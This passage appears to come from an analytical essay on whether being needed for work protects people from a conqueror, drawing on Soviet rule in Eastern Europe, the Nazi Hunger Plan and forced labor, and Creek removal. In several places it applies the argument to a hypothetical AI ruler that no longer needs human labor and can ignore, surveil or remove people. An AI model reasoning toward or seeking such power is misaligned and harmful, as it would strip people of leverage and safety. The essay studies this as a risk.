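Summy thinks that people without leverage over a ruler can use the leverage of others. If the ruler does not need them, he probably needs somebody else, such as voters, soldiers or allies, and those people may refuse him on their behalf. Galtung called this the great chain of nonviolence. The victims' message passes through people socially closer to the ruler until it reaches someone whose refusal would hurt him.

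Summy's main example is the Vietnam War. He argues that the United States needed nothing from the Vietnamese communists but did need American voters, soldiers and draft-age young people, many of whom turned against the war. This is weak evidence for nonviolence by the victims, because the Vietnamese were also killing American soldiers, which gave Americans another reason to want to leave. Summy's second example, the American civil rights movement, is better. Black Southerners won over white liberals and Black voters in the North, who could pressure the national government, which in turn pressured the South. But he probably goes too far in saying that white Southern institutions depended only minimally on Black people. In Montgomery, for example, most of the bus company's passengers were Black, and the company lost a lot of money when they boycotted it.

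Summy also describes a 1953 strike by prisoners at Vorkuta, a Soviet labor camp in the Arctic. Sympathetic Russian guards smuggled in supplies and carried leaflets between the camps. The authorities then brought in soldiers from distant republics who did not speak Russian, and the strike collapsed, though the prisoners won some of their demands. Summy's figures of 250,000 strikers and more than three months are much too high. Historians who have used Soviet archives count fewer than 20,000 strikers over a few weeks, and describe troops shooting dozens of them. His point about the guards still holds, but a ruler with other soldiers available can replace the sympathetic ones.

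Israel's occupation of the Palestinian territories illustrates how weak the links in such a chain can be. According to Andrew Rigby's account of the Israeli peace movement, *Links in the Chain*, Peace Now brought a reported 400,000 people to a demonstration in Tel Aviv in 1982, after massacres in two refugee camps in Lebanon, but would not support soldiers who refused to serve. About 2,500 reservists signed a petition against serving in Lebanon, and courts sentenced about 160 for refusing. Mason and Falk (2016) write that the international community has mostly failed to support Palestinian nonviolence. Third parties have their own interests, and people who depend on them cannot make them act.

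### What the data can show

In the best-known comparison of violent and nonviolent resistance, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones, and that success was much more likely when members of the security forces defected. Dustin Ells Howes, in *The Failure of Pacifism and the Success of Nonviolence*, distinguishes this kind of evidence about methods from the moral case for pacifism.

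The finding about defections fits the dependence theory, since every ruler in the sample needed soldiers. But the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns does not test the theory. A proper test would measure how much each ruler needed the people who refused, and whether refusal worked better where the need was greater. The sample may also leave out the hardest cases. A population that its ruler has already expelled or killed cannot organize a campaign, so a high success rate among campaigns is weak evidence about rulers who want people gone.

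### When the ruler has no use for the work

A strike deprives a ruler of the value of the work people would otherwise have done. If that work is worthless, the ruler loses nothing, whether the ruler is a state or an AI. In the hypothetical example from the first section, a conqueror who has already won the war gains 75 from ruling people whose labor is valuable, and 50 of that comes from their labor. A complete strike cuts the gain to 25, provided the conqueror can collect the resource rents without local workers. If labor is worthless, the conqueror gains 25 with or without a strike.

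Coal is a natural resource, but the Ruhr's coal was of little use to France without German miners. Workers lose their leverage over a resource only when the conqueror can extract it with its own people or machines.

Refusing to work can even help an opponent. The resistance hurt France insofar as it wanted coal, but the idle mines and the collapse of the mark helped the French government towards its second aim, a weaker Germany.

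People whose labor is worthless can still resist by blocking a road, damaging a pipeline or appealing to a soldier's conscience. The ruler then has to spend more on repression or replace the soldier. These methods work only as long as repression is expensive or the ruler needs people who might listen.

A strike that never ends can also put the strikers in danger. In the constructed example, removing the population is worth 35 to the victorious conqueror when its losses from using force are high and 45 when they are low. Both are less than the 75 it gets from ruling people who work, but more than the 25 it gets from ruling people who permanently refuse. The strikers' leverage therefore depends on the conqueror expecting them to return to work. The French applied a limited version of this reasoning in the Ruhr when they expelled officials who would not work for them and installed new institutions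 that answered to Paris.

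## The Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, 1945–1989: long rule over industrial societies

The occupations of France and the Ruhr ended within a few years, too soon to show what a conqueror gains from an industrial society in the long run. The Soviet Union controlled Eastern Europe for more than four decades and faced few strikes. In the first years it took about as large a share of East Germany's output as Germany had taken from France, but by the 1970s it was subsidizing the countries it controlled.

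### Taking the factories or their output

The Soviet zone of occupied Germany, which became East Germany in 1949, was a valuable conquest. According to *Wirtschaft der DDR*, a history of the East German economy, industrial output there grew 65 percent between 1936 and 1944, partly because the Nazi government thought the region safe from bombing and built arms factories in it. The war destroyed about 15 percent of the region's 1944 capacity, leaving it with more industry than before the war.

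Soviet leaders disagreed about what to do with the industry in their zone of Germany. Georgy Malenkov, who ran the committee on reparations, expected Germany to reunite as a neutral country outside Soviet control, so he wanted to ship the factories home while he could. Anastas Mikoyan, who was responsible for the zone's economy, expected the zone to stay Soviet and thought an impoverished borderland would be a burden. Malenkov prevailed for about a year. Then, in June 1946, the Soviet authorities took ownership of more than 200 factories they had meant to dismantle and left them running in Germany.

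The disagreement was about how long Soviet rule would last. Suppose a factory's machines are worth 100 to the conqueror at home, and the factory would deliver goods worth 20 a year if left in place. Ignoring interest, the conqueror gains more by taking the machines unless he expects to stay longer than five years. He also gains more by taking them if he expects the workers to refuse to work, since an army can remove machinery without their cooperation.

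By 1948 the Soviets had dismantled almost a third of the industrial plant that their zone of Germany had in 1944. The historian Rainer Karlsch uses Soviet lists to put the number of dismantled plants at about 3,400, up from his earlier estimate of 2,500 (in *Die Wirtschaft im geteilten und vereinten Deutschland*, edited by Eckart and Roesler, 1999). The western zones lost only 3 to 5 percent of their capacity, according to the publisher's summary of a book by Karlsch. The Soviets preferred to take the most modern machines, so the remaining factories were left with obsolete equipment and more manual work.

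The Soviets also took goods from current production without paying for them. *Wirtschaft der DDR* puts these deliveries at almost 50 percent of the zone's gross national product in 1945–46, about 30 percent until 1949 and about 15 percent in the early 1950s. The East German government gave lower figures. *Provisorische Volkskammer DDR 1949 1950 Dokument 146*, a parliamentary record, puts reparations at 9.8 percent of gross industrial output in 1948, or 14.6 percent with the costs of the occupation authorities. Part of the gap arises because gross output counts some goods twice, such as steel when it leaves the mill and again as part of a truck. But Karlsch notes that East German officials played the burden down, while Western writers tended to exaggerate it.

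Hunger limited what the Soviets could collect. Liberman's threat that people must work or starve is effective only if those who work get enough to eat. In 1947, output in Saxony, the main industrial state, at times fell 40 percent below the previous year's. A harsh winter was partly to blame, but workers also skipped days to look for food in the countryside because their rations barely kept them alive. In October the Soviet authorities promised a daily hot meal to anyone who came to work every day. Factories brought back piece rates in 1948, and new state shops gave people something to buy with the extra money. Industrial output rose from 54 percent of its 1936 level in 1947 to 68 percent in 1949.

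### From reparations to subsidies

East Germany gave the Soviet Union more than it received until 1954, when Moscow handed back the factories it owned there, except for a uranium-mining company. The flow reversed in the second half of the 1950s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted the socialist countries to win an economic contest with the West. He promised East Germany goods and credits to help it match West German consumption, but delivered only part of them.

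*Soviet Economic Policy Towards Eastern Europe* (Crane 1988), a RAND study, describes how the later subsidies worked. The Soviet Union sold its allies oil and raw materials below world prices and overpaid for the machinery it took in return. From 1975 it based its prices on the average world price over the previous five years. If the world price of oil quadrupled and stayed there, an ally would pay 40 percent of the new price after one year and the full price only after five. Moscow also lent its allies about 14 billion rubles from the mid-1970s on, at roughly 3 percent interest.

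The economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vanous put the trade subsidies at $110 billion for 1970–1984, in 1984 dollars, or about $7 billion a year. Crane treats this as an upper bound because he thinks they undervalued East European machinery. Brooks cites a much higher figure, $17 billion a year, from a 1988 report that shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov. World oil prices had fallen by then, which should have made the subsidy smaller. The subsidies were therefore large, but the estimates conflict too much to establish their size.

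Crane thinks Moscow paid mainly to prevent unrest. Higher work quotas had set off the East German strikes of 1953, falling living standards had contributed to the Hungarian revolution of 1956, and Polish workers had repeatedly gone on strike over threats to their living standards. By letting energy prices rise slowly, Moscow could avoid another crisis and the expense of suppressing it. Marrese and Vanous argued instead that Moscow was buying each country's allegiance. Crane objects that Soviet spending on Poland in 1980 and 1981, when Polish unrest was most dangerous, did not rise faster than spending on calmer countries.

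On either explanation, the subsidies bought political quiet and loyalty, so they should be counted with the cost of repression. A conqueror might have to pay them even if the people's work were worthless, as long as unrest was expensive to put down. A conqueror that could police the region cheaply and did not need its people as allies would have little reason to pay them.

### Liberman's balance and Brooks's

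*The Costs of the Soviet Empire* (Wolf 1985) estimated that the empire cost an average of 3.5 percent of Soviet gross national product from 1971 to 1980. A follow-up with the same title (Wolf 1986) found that the costs fell appreciably in 1981–1983 but remained substantial. A related RAND estimate, cited by Brooks, puts the cost at up to 3 percent in 1980, with 64 percent of it spent in Eastern Europe, so that region alone would have cost up to about 1.9 percent of Soviet output. These estimates cover only costs, so they cannot show whether the empire paid.

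Liberman concluded that the Soviet empire paid. He accepted that the subsidies were large but argued that the East European governments spent more than that on their own armies, which added to Soviet military power. He also attributed little of the cost of the Soviet garrisons to controlling Eastern Europe. Moscow had intervened on a large scale only three times, which he took as evidence that the troops were mostly there to face the West.

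Brooks draws the opposite conclusion from the same three interventions. East Europeans may have stayed quiet because the troops were there, in which case the garrisons were a cost of occupation even in years when they did not intervene. He also doubts that the Soviet allies' armies were worth their cost. The Soviet Union had invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and Poland had been under martial law, so the loyalty of all three armies was doubtful. Only the East German army might have matched NATO's forces, and it would have had to fight West Germans.

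A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these judgments. Suppose the subsidies cost Moscow 17 a year, the allied armies cost their own governments 20, and the Soviet garrisons cost 10. If the armies were worth their full cost to Moscow and the garrisons were there only to face NATO, Moscow gains 3. If a third of the garrisons' cost counts as occupation, the gain disappears. If the armies were worth only half their cost, Moscow loses 7 even if none of the garrisons' cost counts as occupation.

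Brooks has the better argument about the later decades. Soviet leaders came to regard the empire as an expensive burden, and Brooks considers this a principal reason they gave it up. Liberman acknowledged that newly opened archives might change the assessment. The early years in East Germany were clearly profitable in the narrow sense, though Brooks points out that Moscow could extract very little from the other countries it occupied. The result is worse for Moscow if outside retaliation counts too, since Soviet domination of the region provoked the creation of NATO and a costly arms race, as the Times Higher Education review of Liberman's book notes.

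### Quiet workers and a weak economy

Even without much open resistance, the East German economy fell far behind. In *Falling Behind*, Sleifer (2003) found that industrial output per worker dropped from 91 percent of the West German level in 1936 to 31 percent in 1991. The 1991 figure exaggerates the damage done under Soviet control, because sudden Western competition was closing East German factories in the year after reunification.

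*The roots of economic failure* (Ritschl and Vonyó, 2014) concludes that the dismantling cannot explain the gap alone. Ritschl's *An Exercise in Futility* had already found that migration offset the loss of machines, so East and West Germany had similar amounts of capital per worker around 1950. The unpaid deliveries did more lasting harm because East Germany cut investment to protect living standards. In the late 1980s, some factories were still using machinery from the first quarter of the century.

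Sleifer puts much of the emphasis on central planning. East German managers had little say over prices, quantities or investment, and no competitor could drive them out of business with a better product. The Soviet Union had imposed this system on Eastern Europe and used it to tie the region's trade to its own. Crane concludes that the region was therefore worth much less to Moscow than if it had performed as well as Western Europe. But the Soviet Union had the same system at home, so we cannot attribute the whole loss to foreign rule.

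### Losses that depend on human skill

Brooks considers the Soviet empire consistent with his view that advanced economies yield less than their conquerors hope, because its burden on the Soviet Union grew as Eastern Europe modernized. This is weak support, because the burden also grew when world oil prices rose, and Crane's account of the subsidies explains that growth without reference to modern production. Brooks himself also concedes that Eastern Europe lagged far behind the West.

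Some of the losses Brooks predicts come from the shift toward knowledge-based work. Unlike farmland, skilled people can leave, and those with the most valuable skills often find it easiest. East Germany lost so many workers to the West that it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. But a ruthless ruler can close the border, and Brooks does not put much weight on this problem. He is more concerned that the conqueror cannot move such an economy home. The Soviets could take German scientists and machines, but moving a whole skilled workforce would have destroyed much of what made it productive.

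Brooks argues that investors will not trust a conqueror. He draws on the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who argued that rulers can credibly promise not to confiscate profits only by accepting limits on their own power. A conqueror answers to no voters or courts in the conquered territory. He can invest his own country's money there, but that leaves less for innovation at home. Foreign lenders will probably charge him high interest.

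Many companies have loosened their hierarchies because close supervision tends to reduce innovation. A conqueror cannot easily do the same, since he also has to check that people are not supplying the resistance. Brooks expects the damage to accumulate. For example, if conquest cut an economy's growth from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, its output after forty years would be about a third smaller than without the conquest.

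A conqueror who has no use for human labor avoids nearly all of these losses, though he may still watch engineers for signs of revolt. The shortage of investment matters only if he needs other people's money to build whatever replaces the workers. Oil and other natural resources are a partial exception to the argument even for conquerors who need labor, because the value of these resources depends much less on local skill.

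### Losses that depend on suppliers abroad

Dispersed production causes other losses. If a conqueror captures only Brooks's transmission factory and wants cars, he has to build or convert plants to make the other parts, or buy them abroad. He could instead keep selling transmissions to the carmaker, but Brooks expects the carmaker to look for another supplier, because sanctions, confiscation or a counterattack could cut off deliveries. He also expects the carmaker to stop investing in the factory, which would soon be out of date. In his data from the 1990s, production appears to have been most dispersed in industries such as machinery, computers, electronic components and transportation equipment, which are also especially useful for building military power.

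Companies had begun to divide up research as well. In 1992 IBM, Siemens and Toshiba, based in three countries, agreed to share the cost of developing a new chip. By one count, new alliances of this kind in information technology and biotechnology rose from about 7 a year in the early 1970s to 271 in the mid-1980s. A conqueror who seizes one partner may get only part of the technology, and the others may stop cooperating. His attack could also destroy a laboratory that his own country's companies rely on.

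A chip factory that lacks an essential chemical stands idle whether people or machines run it. But this dependence protects the conquered territory only while the chemical's supplier is out of the conqueror's reach and he cannot make the chemical himself. The research alliances are a mixed case, because a conqueror whose machines can do the research no longer needs the partner's scientists but may still need its equipment.

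Brooks's last argument is that foreign investment has become easier, so a country's companies can often buy what its army might otherwise seize. By 1989 American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, and Brooks sees no reason for the United States to conquer Canada. In the constructed example from the first section, easier investment raises the return from trade. If Canadian labor became worthless, American investors could still profit by buying Canadian mines and forests, but they would have little reason to buy a company whose main asset was its staff.

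## The German-occupied Soviet Union, 1941–1944: people written off, then needed as workers

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, a year after defeating France. It was paying French factories to make trucks, but it planned to let tens of millions of Soviet people starve because it wanted the food they ate more than anything they could make. Within months it decided to use some of them as workers instead, and by the summer of 1944 about 2.7 million Soviet citizens were working in Germany. Because the conqueror and the population stayed the same, we can use this change to ask whether being needed protected anyone.

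### The plan to starve the cities

The British blockade had cut Germany off from food imports, and its leaders remembered the hunger of the First World War. Herbert Backe, the second-ranking official in the food ministry, proposed to make up the shortage from the Soviet Union. Ukraine and other fertile regions grew more grain than they consumed, and the northern forest regions and big cities depended on the rest. If Germany stopped those shipments, it could take the grain for itself. According to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a volume on war and civilians, the planners defined this food as "surplus" and later estimated that 30 million people would starve. Historians call the scheme the Hunger Plan.

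Backe presented it to other officials on May 2, 1941. The minutes survive in Harvard Law School's Nuremberg collection as *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union* (1941). According to the minutes, Germany could continue the war only if Russia fed all the German armed forces in the war's third year, and "many millions of people" would starve as a result. Backe's agricultural staff issued more explicit guidelines three weeks later. According to these, the people of the northern zone would "become redundant" and would have to die or move to Siberia, and feeding them from the fertile regions would leave less for Europe.

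On this reasoning, even a skilled machinist in Leningrad was worthless to Germany if his work was worth less than his bread, and the blockade had made bread very valuable. The plan still relied on some of the population. Germany needed Ukrainian farmers to grow the grain, and the minutes list a few industries that could reopen, such as ironworks and vehicle factories. The minutes also record a need for special troops to guard the areas between the main roads, so the planners expected to use troops for repression even where they wanted nothing from the inhabitants.

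Historians disagree about how many German leaders supported the plan. Alex J. Kay compares the May meeting with the Wannsee conference of January 1942, at which officials discussed the murder of Europe's Jews, and finds broad agreement among those present. Arnold and Lübbers (2007), in *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht*, reply that the minutes record demands Backe made with Hitler's backing but do not show that anyone else endorsed them. General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' economic office, had asked in March whether the policy should be "exploitation or cannibalization". He wanted working mines, oil wells and farms. Arnold and Lübbers are probably right that a one-page document cannot prove a consensus. Their account also suggests that German officials valued Soviet labor differently depending on their responsibilities, since an official in charge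 of food had reason to see the city population as a drain on supplies, while one in charge of armaments had reason to see part of it as a workforce.

Germany carried out only part of the plan. The army had too few troops to seal off whole regions, and people slipped into the countryside or bought food on the black market. Some soldiers gave food back to starving women and children, the kind of refusal Galtung's chain of nonviolence relies on. More than a million civilians still died in smaller blockades, above all in besieged Leningrad and in Jewish ghettos. Starving a population required tight control over its movements, and Germany had the most control over its prisoners of war.

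### The prisoners of war

Germany captured 3.35 million Soviet soldiers in the second half of 1941 and 5.7 million by the end of the war. *Soviet prisoners of war*, published by Munich's documentation center on Nazi history (nsdoku), reports that 2 million died within a few months and more than 1 million died afterward. Historians mostly estimate the total for the whole war at between 2.8 and 3.3 million deaths.

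Estimates of monthly prisoner deaths conflict. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) gives almost 5,000 deaths a day for October 1941, or about 150,000 for the month. USHMM's *Labor Deployment of Soviet Prisoners of War* gives roughly 400,000 for November and December together. Other estimates run from 300,000 to 500,000 in each month from October to January. The higher range fits the total better. The lower figures would leave well over a million deaths for the summer and the last weeks of the winter, but most accounts place the worst starvation in the late fall.

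Historians disagree about whether the prisoners died from deliberate neglect or from a breakdown in supply after the army captured more than a million men in the great encirclements of September and October. Christian Streit argued that those responsible purposely failed to prepare food for the prisoners, but Arnold and Lübbers consider this disproved. Whatever the planners intended in the spring, supply problems cannot fully explain the deaths that fall. On October 21 the army's quartermaster general, Eduard Wagner, cut the ration for non-working prisoners to 1,487 calories a day, and the camps often delivered less. In November he acknowledged that these men, more than half of the 2.3 million prisoners the army then held, would starve.

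Wagner's order sorted people by whether they worked, though many of the working prisoners starved as well. Ten days later, with the advance slowed and Germany short of workers, Hitler ordered the use of the surviving prisoners in the German economy. In August he had stopped a transfer of 200,000 prisoners, partly because Nazi leaders thought that Slavs and communists would endanger the German public.

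By then few of the prisoners could work. In December the army high command distributed a leaflet, reproduced by USHMM, to camp commanders and employers. It described almost all the prisoners as severely malnourished and ruled out any increase in rations. Employers were to get more work out of the same food by splitting the hot meal in two, heating the barracks, drying wet clothes and demanding less at first. Many employers and commanders refused to take even these steps.

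### Workers from the east

In March 1942 Hitler put Fritz Sauckel in charge of finding workers throughout occupied Europe. According to *Forced Labor in the Third Reich* (Spoerer 2010), his officials in the Soviet territories gave local administrations quotas of "volunteers", and when a quota went unmet, German forces seized people in the villages. They also raided cafés and movie theaters and took anyone who could not prove they had a job. The captives traveled to Germany in closed freight cars.

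Spoerer and Jochen Fleischhacker estimate that Germany brought in about 2.8 million Soviet civilians during the war. In August 1944 about 2.1 million of them were there, along with more than 600,000 Soviet prisoners of war. Together they made up over a third of the foreign civilians and prisoners of war working in Germany.

The Germans called the civilians *Ostarbeiter*, eastern workers, and made them wear a badge. After a special tax and deductions for room and board, they took home a few marks a week or less, while a skilled German or West European worker earned 40 to 50. They also cost little to guard. The first camps had barbed wire and sentries, but the authorities concluded within months that these were unnecessary, because the workers were a thousand miles from home and had nowhere to go. The distance also made it harder for them to resist.

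Germany began these raids only months after starving two million men, many of whom could have done the work. Its leaders had expected to win the war quickly. Suppose that feeding a prisoner through the winter costs 10, and that his labor will be worth 40 if the war goes on and nothing if it ends. If the conqueror thinks the chance of a long war is one in ten, he expects a return of 4 and lets the prisoner starve. If he thinks the chance is even, he expects 20 and feeds him. Labor that looks worthless can become valuable again, but a conqueror who has killed the workers because of a bad forecast cannot reverse the decision.

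### Whether being needed helped

Deaths among the prisoners averaged almost 300,000 a month from the invasion through the winter of 1941–42, and about 25,000 a month for the rest of the war. The number of prisoners fell too, but by much less, so each man's risk of dying must have dropped several-fold.

| Group | Share who died |
|---|---|
| Soviet soldiers captured in 1941, by early 1942 | about 60% |
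| Soviet prisoners alive in early 1942 or captured later, to the end of the war | about 27% |
| Polish and Soviet civilian workers | under 10% |
| Italian soldiers interned after Italy's surrender in 1943 | 6–7% |

The need for labor can explain only part of this improvement. Death rates peaked after Hitler's order, and conditions in the camps did not improve much until June 1942. By then supplies were arriving more reliably, the camps were less crowded because so many prisoners had died, and the survivors were probably the hardiest. USHMM's *Forced Labor* reports that rations improved slightly from January 1942 but stayed far below those of other prisoners. It also reports that deaths rose steeply again in 1943 and 1944, when labor was scarcer than ever.

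The civilians did better than the prisoners, even though many did similar work. Some of the gap arose because the prisoners were already starving when they started work. Nazi policy also ranked foreigners by race and politics. Spoerer (2002), in *Recent findings on forced labor under the Nazi regime*, calls the Soviet prisoners "less-than-slaves", because an ordinary slaveholder has a financial interest in keeping his slaves alive.

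In March 1944 the government officially raised the eastern workers' wages to roughly those of Polish workers, and in August it raised their rations to those of other prisoners. It did so partly because it needed labor, and officials had found that better food and pay increased output disproportionately. They also wanted to turn these workers against the advancing Red Army. Spoerer doubts that the workers gained much. Survivors hardly mention the changes, and employers and corrupt kitchen staff could ignore the new rules because the workers had nobody to complain to.

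People who could not work, including the workers' babies, gained least from the German demand for labor. The Germans sent seriously ill civilian workers home, and they shot many sick or disabled prisoners of war or left them to die. At first they also sent pregnant women home, until they noticed that some women were becoming pregnant in order to leave. From late 1942 they kept pregnant women in Germany to work, pressed or forced many to have abortions, and put many of the babies in homes without enough milk. Spoerer cites infant death rates of 25 to 50 percent.

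Even people doing important work were in danger if an employer could replace them at little cost. The chemical company I.G. Farben used about 35,000 concentration camp prisoners at its plant near Auschwitz, and between 23,000 and 30,000 of them died. It had arranged to pay nothing for a sick prisoner after 21 days and to keep the share of sick prisoners at 5 percent or below, so the camp took the sick away and sent others. Prisoners on factory production lines died much less often than those on construction sites. Training a prisoner for a production line could take weeks, and the employer lost that investment if the prisoner died. Spoerer's rule of thumb is that the more skill a job required, the better a prisoner's chances of survival.

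The reversal of 1941 is good evidence that the need for labor changed policy, because the regime's beliefs about Slavs hardly changed in the ten days between Wagner's ration cut and Hitler's order. It is much weaker evidence of how many lives that need saved, since supplies, crowding and the weather also changed. It also does not show how a conqueror would treat people he had no use for but did not despise, because in 1941 the Nazis both despised the prisoners and thought they could do without them. Statistical comparisons of many governments are better suited to separating the effects of contempt from those of not needing labor.

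### What Germany got from the east

Germany obtained far less from the occupied Soviet Union than from Western Europe. In *German Rule in Russia* (1957), the historian Alexander Dallin put the contribution of the occupied east at about a seventh of what Germany obtained from France. Around 60 million people lived under German rule there, compared with 40 million in France, so Germany obtained about a tenth as much per person. Part of the gap is explained by poverty, since Soviet incomes before the war were roughly half the French level. But even as a share of prewar income, Germany took only about a fifth as much as it did from France. These estimates are rough, partly because the German army ate so much of the food on the spot.

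They also leave out most of the value of the people Germany deported. Scherner and White cite an estimate that foreign labor in Germany was worth about 10 percent of German war spending. If Soviet workers produced as much as the average foreign worker, their labor was worth 3 to 4 percent of that spending, and probably less because they were so badly fed. Germany covered a quarter to a third of its war costs from abroad, so this was a small part of the total. Some of the money from France paid for the war in the east.

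Much of the difference comes from destruction. In 1941 the Soviet government moved about 1,500 large factories out of the invaders' reach and wrecked much of what it left behind. When the Germans reached the Maikop oil fields in 1942, they found the wells destroyed and got almost no oil. An oil field needs few workers, but a retreating army can still make it useless to the conqueror. The Soviet Union had been selling Germany oil and grain until the day of the invasion.

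German policy made the losses worse. Klemann and Kudryashov, in *Occupied Economies*, argue that Germany had to choose between plundering a conquered country and using its economy. The economy kept functioning where Germany chose production, while plunder led to partisan warfare, a collapse of normal society and, in some countries, the destruction of much of the workforce. The fighting also did more damage in the east, and the forests and marshes there suited partisans, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of German policy. But the labor raids gave young people a strong reason to join the partisans, who attacked railways and collected food that Germany wanted. This added to the cost of repression and left Germany less to take.

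Germany was far more ruthless in the east than in France and got much less for it, which is a problem for the claim that ruthlessness pays. Liberman's argument can accommodate this result if coercion also has to offer something to those who obey. A French worker who cooperated could expect wages and a ration card, but people in the east who cooperated might still starve or be deported to Germany, so they gained little by obeying.

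### Labor and the murder of the Jews

The murder of the Jews is the main objection to an economic reading of German policy. In 1942, while Sauckel's men hunted for workers across Europe, the SS killed millions of Jews in occupied Poland. USHMM treats the contrast with the treatment of Soviet prisoners as a sign of how committed the regime was to the killing. At camps such as Treblinka and Sobibor, the SS murdered nearly everyone on arrival, including people able to work. At Auschwitz it selected some for labor, but Spoerer writes that for Jewish prisoners this at first only postponed death. In two days in November 1943, the SS shot about 42,000 Jews in labor camps around Lublin, many of whom were working in war industries.

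Several historians nevertheless find economic motives in parts of the policy. Götz Aly and Susanne Heim argue that German planners regarded Poland as overpopulated and saw the removal of its Jews as a way to modernize the economy. Christian Gerlach argues that the food shortages of 1942 led officials in Poland to press for the rapid murder of Jews who were not doing essential work, because Germany wanted the food for itself. The timing of the killings and the temporary exemption of many skilled workers give his argument some support.

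Food shortages may explain why the killing accelerated, but not why officials chose the Jews or why the SS later killed many of the workers it had exempted. The historian Ulrich Herbert describes a contest between racist ideology and economic pragmatism. As Spoerer summarizes it, the security forces insisted on the racial hierarchy even when it hurt production, while the armaments officials would improve conditions if the extra output was worth more than the cost. The armaments officials gained influence as the war went badly. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, began leasing out more camp prisoners in 1942, and the SS eventually brought Jewish prisoners back into Germany to work. A few employers, including Oskar Schindler and Berthold Beitz, saved Jewish workers by insisting that they could not be replaced.

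The constructed example from the first section can also account for a conqueror's hatred. In that example, the conqueror gains 75 from ruling people whose labor is valuable and 45 from removing them when force takes few resources. If he values their disappearance for its own sake at more than 30, he will remove them despite the loss. When their labor is worthless, ruling them brings 25 and removing them still brings 45, so a conqueror who values their survival at more than 20 will let them live.

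## North America: settlers who wanted land and not local labor

German planners treated millions of Soviet people as expendable, then found within months that they needed workers. In the American South, the opposite change took about a century. English colonists at first depended on Native people as hunters, customers and allies, but the colonists' descendants wanted the land and had other people to work it.

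### The deerskin trade

Fur traders needed Native people alive, skilled and free to move. Hunters who knew the country killed the animals, their families dressed the skins, and traders paid with cloth, kettles, guns and rum. An army could have seized one season's skins, but it could hardly have sent the hunters back into the woods and relied on them to return with more.

In the South the trade was mostly in deerskins, which English workshops made into breeches, gloves and book covers. Many came from the Muscogee, whom the English called Creeks. They were an alliance of towns in what is now Georgia and Alabama, and New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Muscogee (Creek) Indians* puts their population at about 10,000 in 1715. In the 1750s Savannah alone may have exported more than 60,000 skins a year.

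The Creeks were also worth having as allies. Facing South's *Like Snow Before the Sun* (1992) describes the inland nations as numerous and strong enough for rival empires to court them. A British colony that attacked them risked driving them into an alliance with France or Spain.

*Exports and Slow Economic Growth in the Lower South Region, 1720-1800* (Mancall, Rosenbloom and Weiss, 2006) estimates what the Carolinas and Georgia sold abroad. The last column below shows its deerskin figures divided by its population figures, which include enslaved people.

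| Year | Deerskin exports (thousands of pounds) | Cotton exports (thousands of pounds) | Non-Native population (thousands) | Deerskins per person (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1730 | 229 | none listed | 60 | 3.8 |
| 1750 | 285 | none listed | 143 | 2.0 |
| 1770 | 376 | 2 | 346 | 1.1 |
| 1790 | 71 | 112 | 762 | 0.1 |
| 1800 | 146 | 18,681 | 1,091 | 0.1 |

The deerskin trade lost importance to the colonists well before it shrank. Deerskin exports in 1770 were the highest in the series, but exports of rice and indigo had grown much faster. Deerskins made up about 22 percent of Charleston's exports in 1746–47 and about 7 percent of the whole region's in 1768–72. After the Revolution deer became scarce and the trade collapsed, though the figures exaggerate the fall because Creek hunters sold many of their skins through Spanish Florida.

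### How the Creeks lost their land

New Georgia Encyclopedia says that once the deer were gone, Georgia saw the Creeks as obstacles to plantation slavery rather than as trading partners. The Creeks ceded land in treaties of 1790, 1802 and 1805. The federal government meanwhile encouraged them to become ranchers and planters, which divided them so badly that civil war broke out in 1813. American troops intervened, and at Horseshoe Bend in March 1814 General Andrew Jackson's force killed 800 Creeks. The peace treaty took 22 million acres, more than 900 for each of the roughly 23,000 Creeks who later went west. Much of that land belonged to Creeks who had fought on Jackson's side.

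In 1825 a Creek leader named William McIntosh signed away the nation's remaining land in Georgia and a large tract in Alabama. He and his followers received $200,000 and land in the west, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Creek Indian Removal*. The Creek council had him executed, and the federal government annulled the treaty, the only time it overturned a ratified treaty with a Native nation. The replacement treaty of 1826 still gave Georgia its share of the land.

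In 1832 the about 20,000 Creeks who remained in Alabama gave up their sovereignty over the land in exchange for legal title to pieces of it, 640 acres for each chief and 320 for each of the other families. Squatters moved in anyway, and speculators cheated many families out of their parcels. Fighting broke out in the spring of 1836, and President Jackson used it to justify removing all the Creeks. Soldiers marched captured fighters away in chains and then rounded up the Creeks who had stayed at peace. More than 23,000 Creeks moved west between 1827 and 1837.

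Some Creek men were still useful to the government in 1836, as soldiers against the Seminoles in Florida. Officials told the men's families that they could stay in Alabama until the service ended. White residents harassed the families in their camp, and the government moved them to the coast, where many died of disease. After the men returned, the government shipped them all west. About 300 of them died when their steamboat was cut in two by another.

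Productive work didn't protect people either. Carlos, Feir and Redish report in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that the Cherokees, the Creeks' northern neighbors, farmed their land and produced a surplus. But Georgia's settlers got none of it, and the cultivated fields and a gold discovery made them want the land more. The army expelled the Cherokees in 1838. About a quarter of them died during the removal, according to Digital Library of Georgia's *Southeastern Native American Documents, 1730-1842*.

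The government also pressed Native communities in Michigan to leave, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. Carlos and colleagues think the main reason was probably weaker demand for the land, which had a harsher climate. White Americans did not obviously respect Native people more in Michigan than in Georgia, so the contrast suggests that the value of the land mattered a good deal.

### Raid or trade

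Until the 1830s the United States got most of its Native land by treaty. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) explains the later shift to war by comparing the costs of fighting and bargaining. As in Fearon's model, the cost of fighting gives both sides a reason to bargain. Suppose a tract is worth 100 to the settlers and 80 to the nation that owns it, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each of them 30. War is then worth 20 to the settlers and 10 to the nation, so both prefer a sale at any price between 10 and 80.

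The early republic was in roughly this position. It had little money and hardly any army, and it feared that Native nations would side with Britain or Spain. Carlos and colleagues quote a 1792 letter in which Thomas Jefferson complained that a few intruders' settlements could start an Indian war and cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes." He preferred to send soldiers against the intruders.

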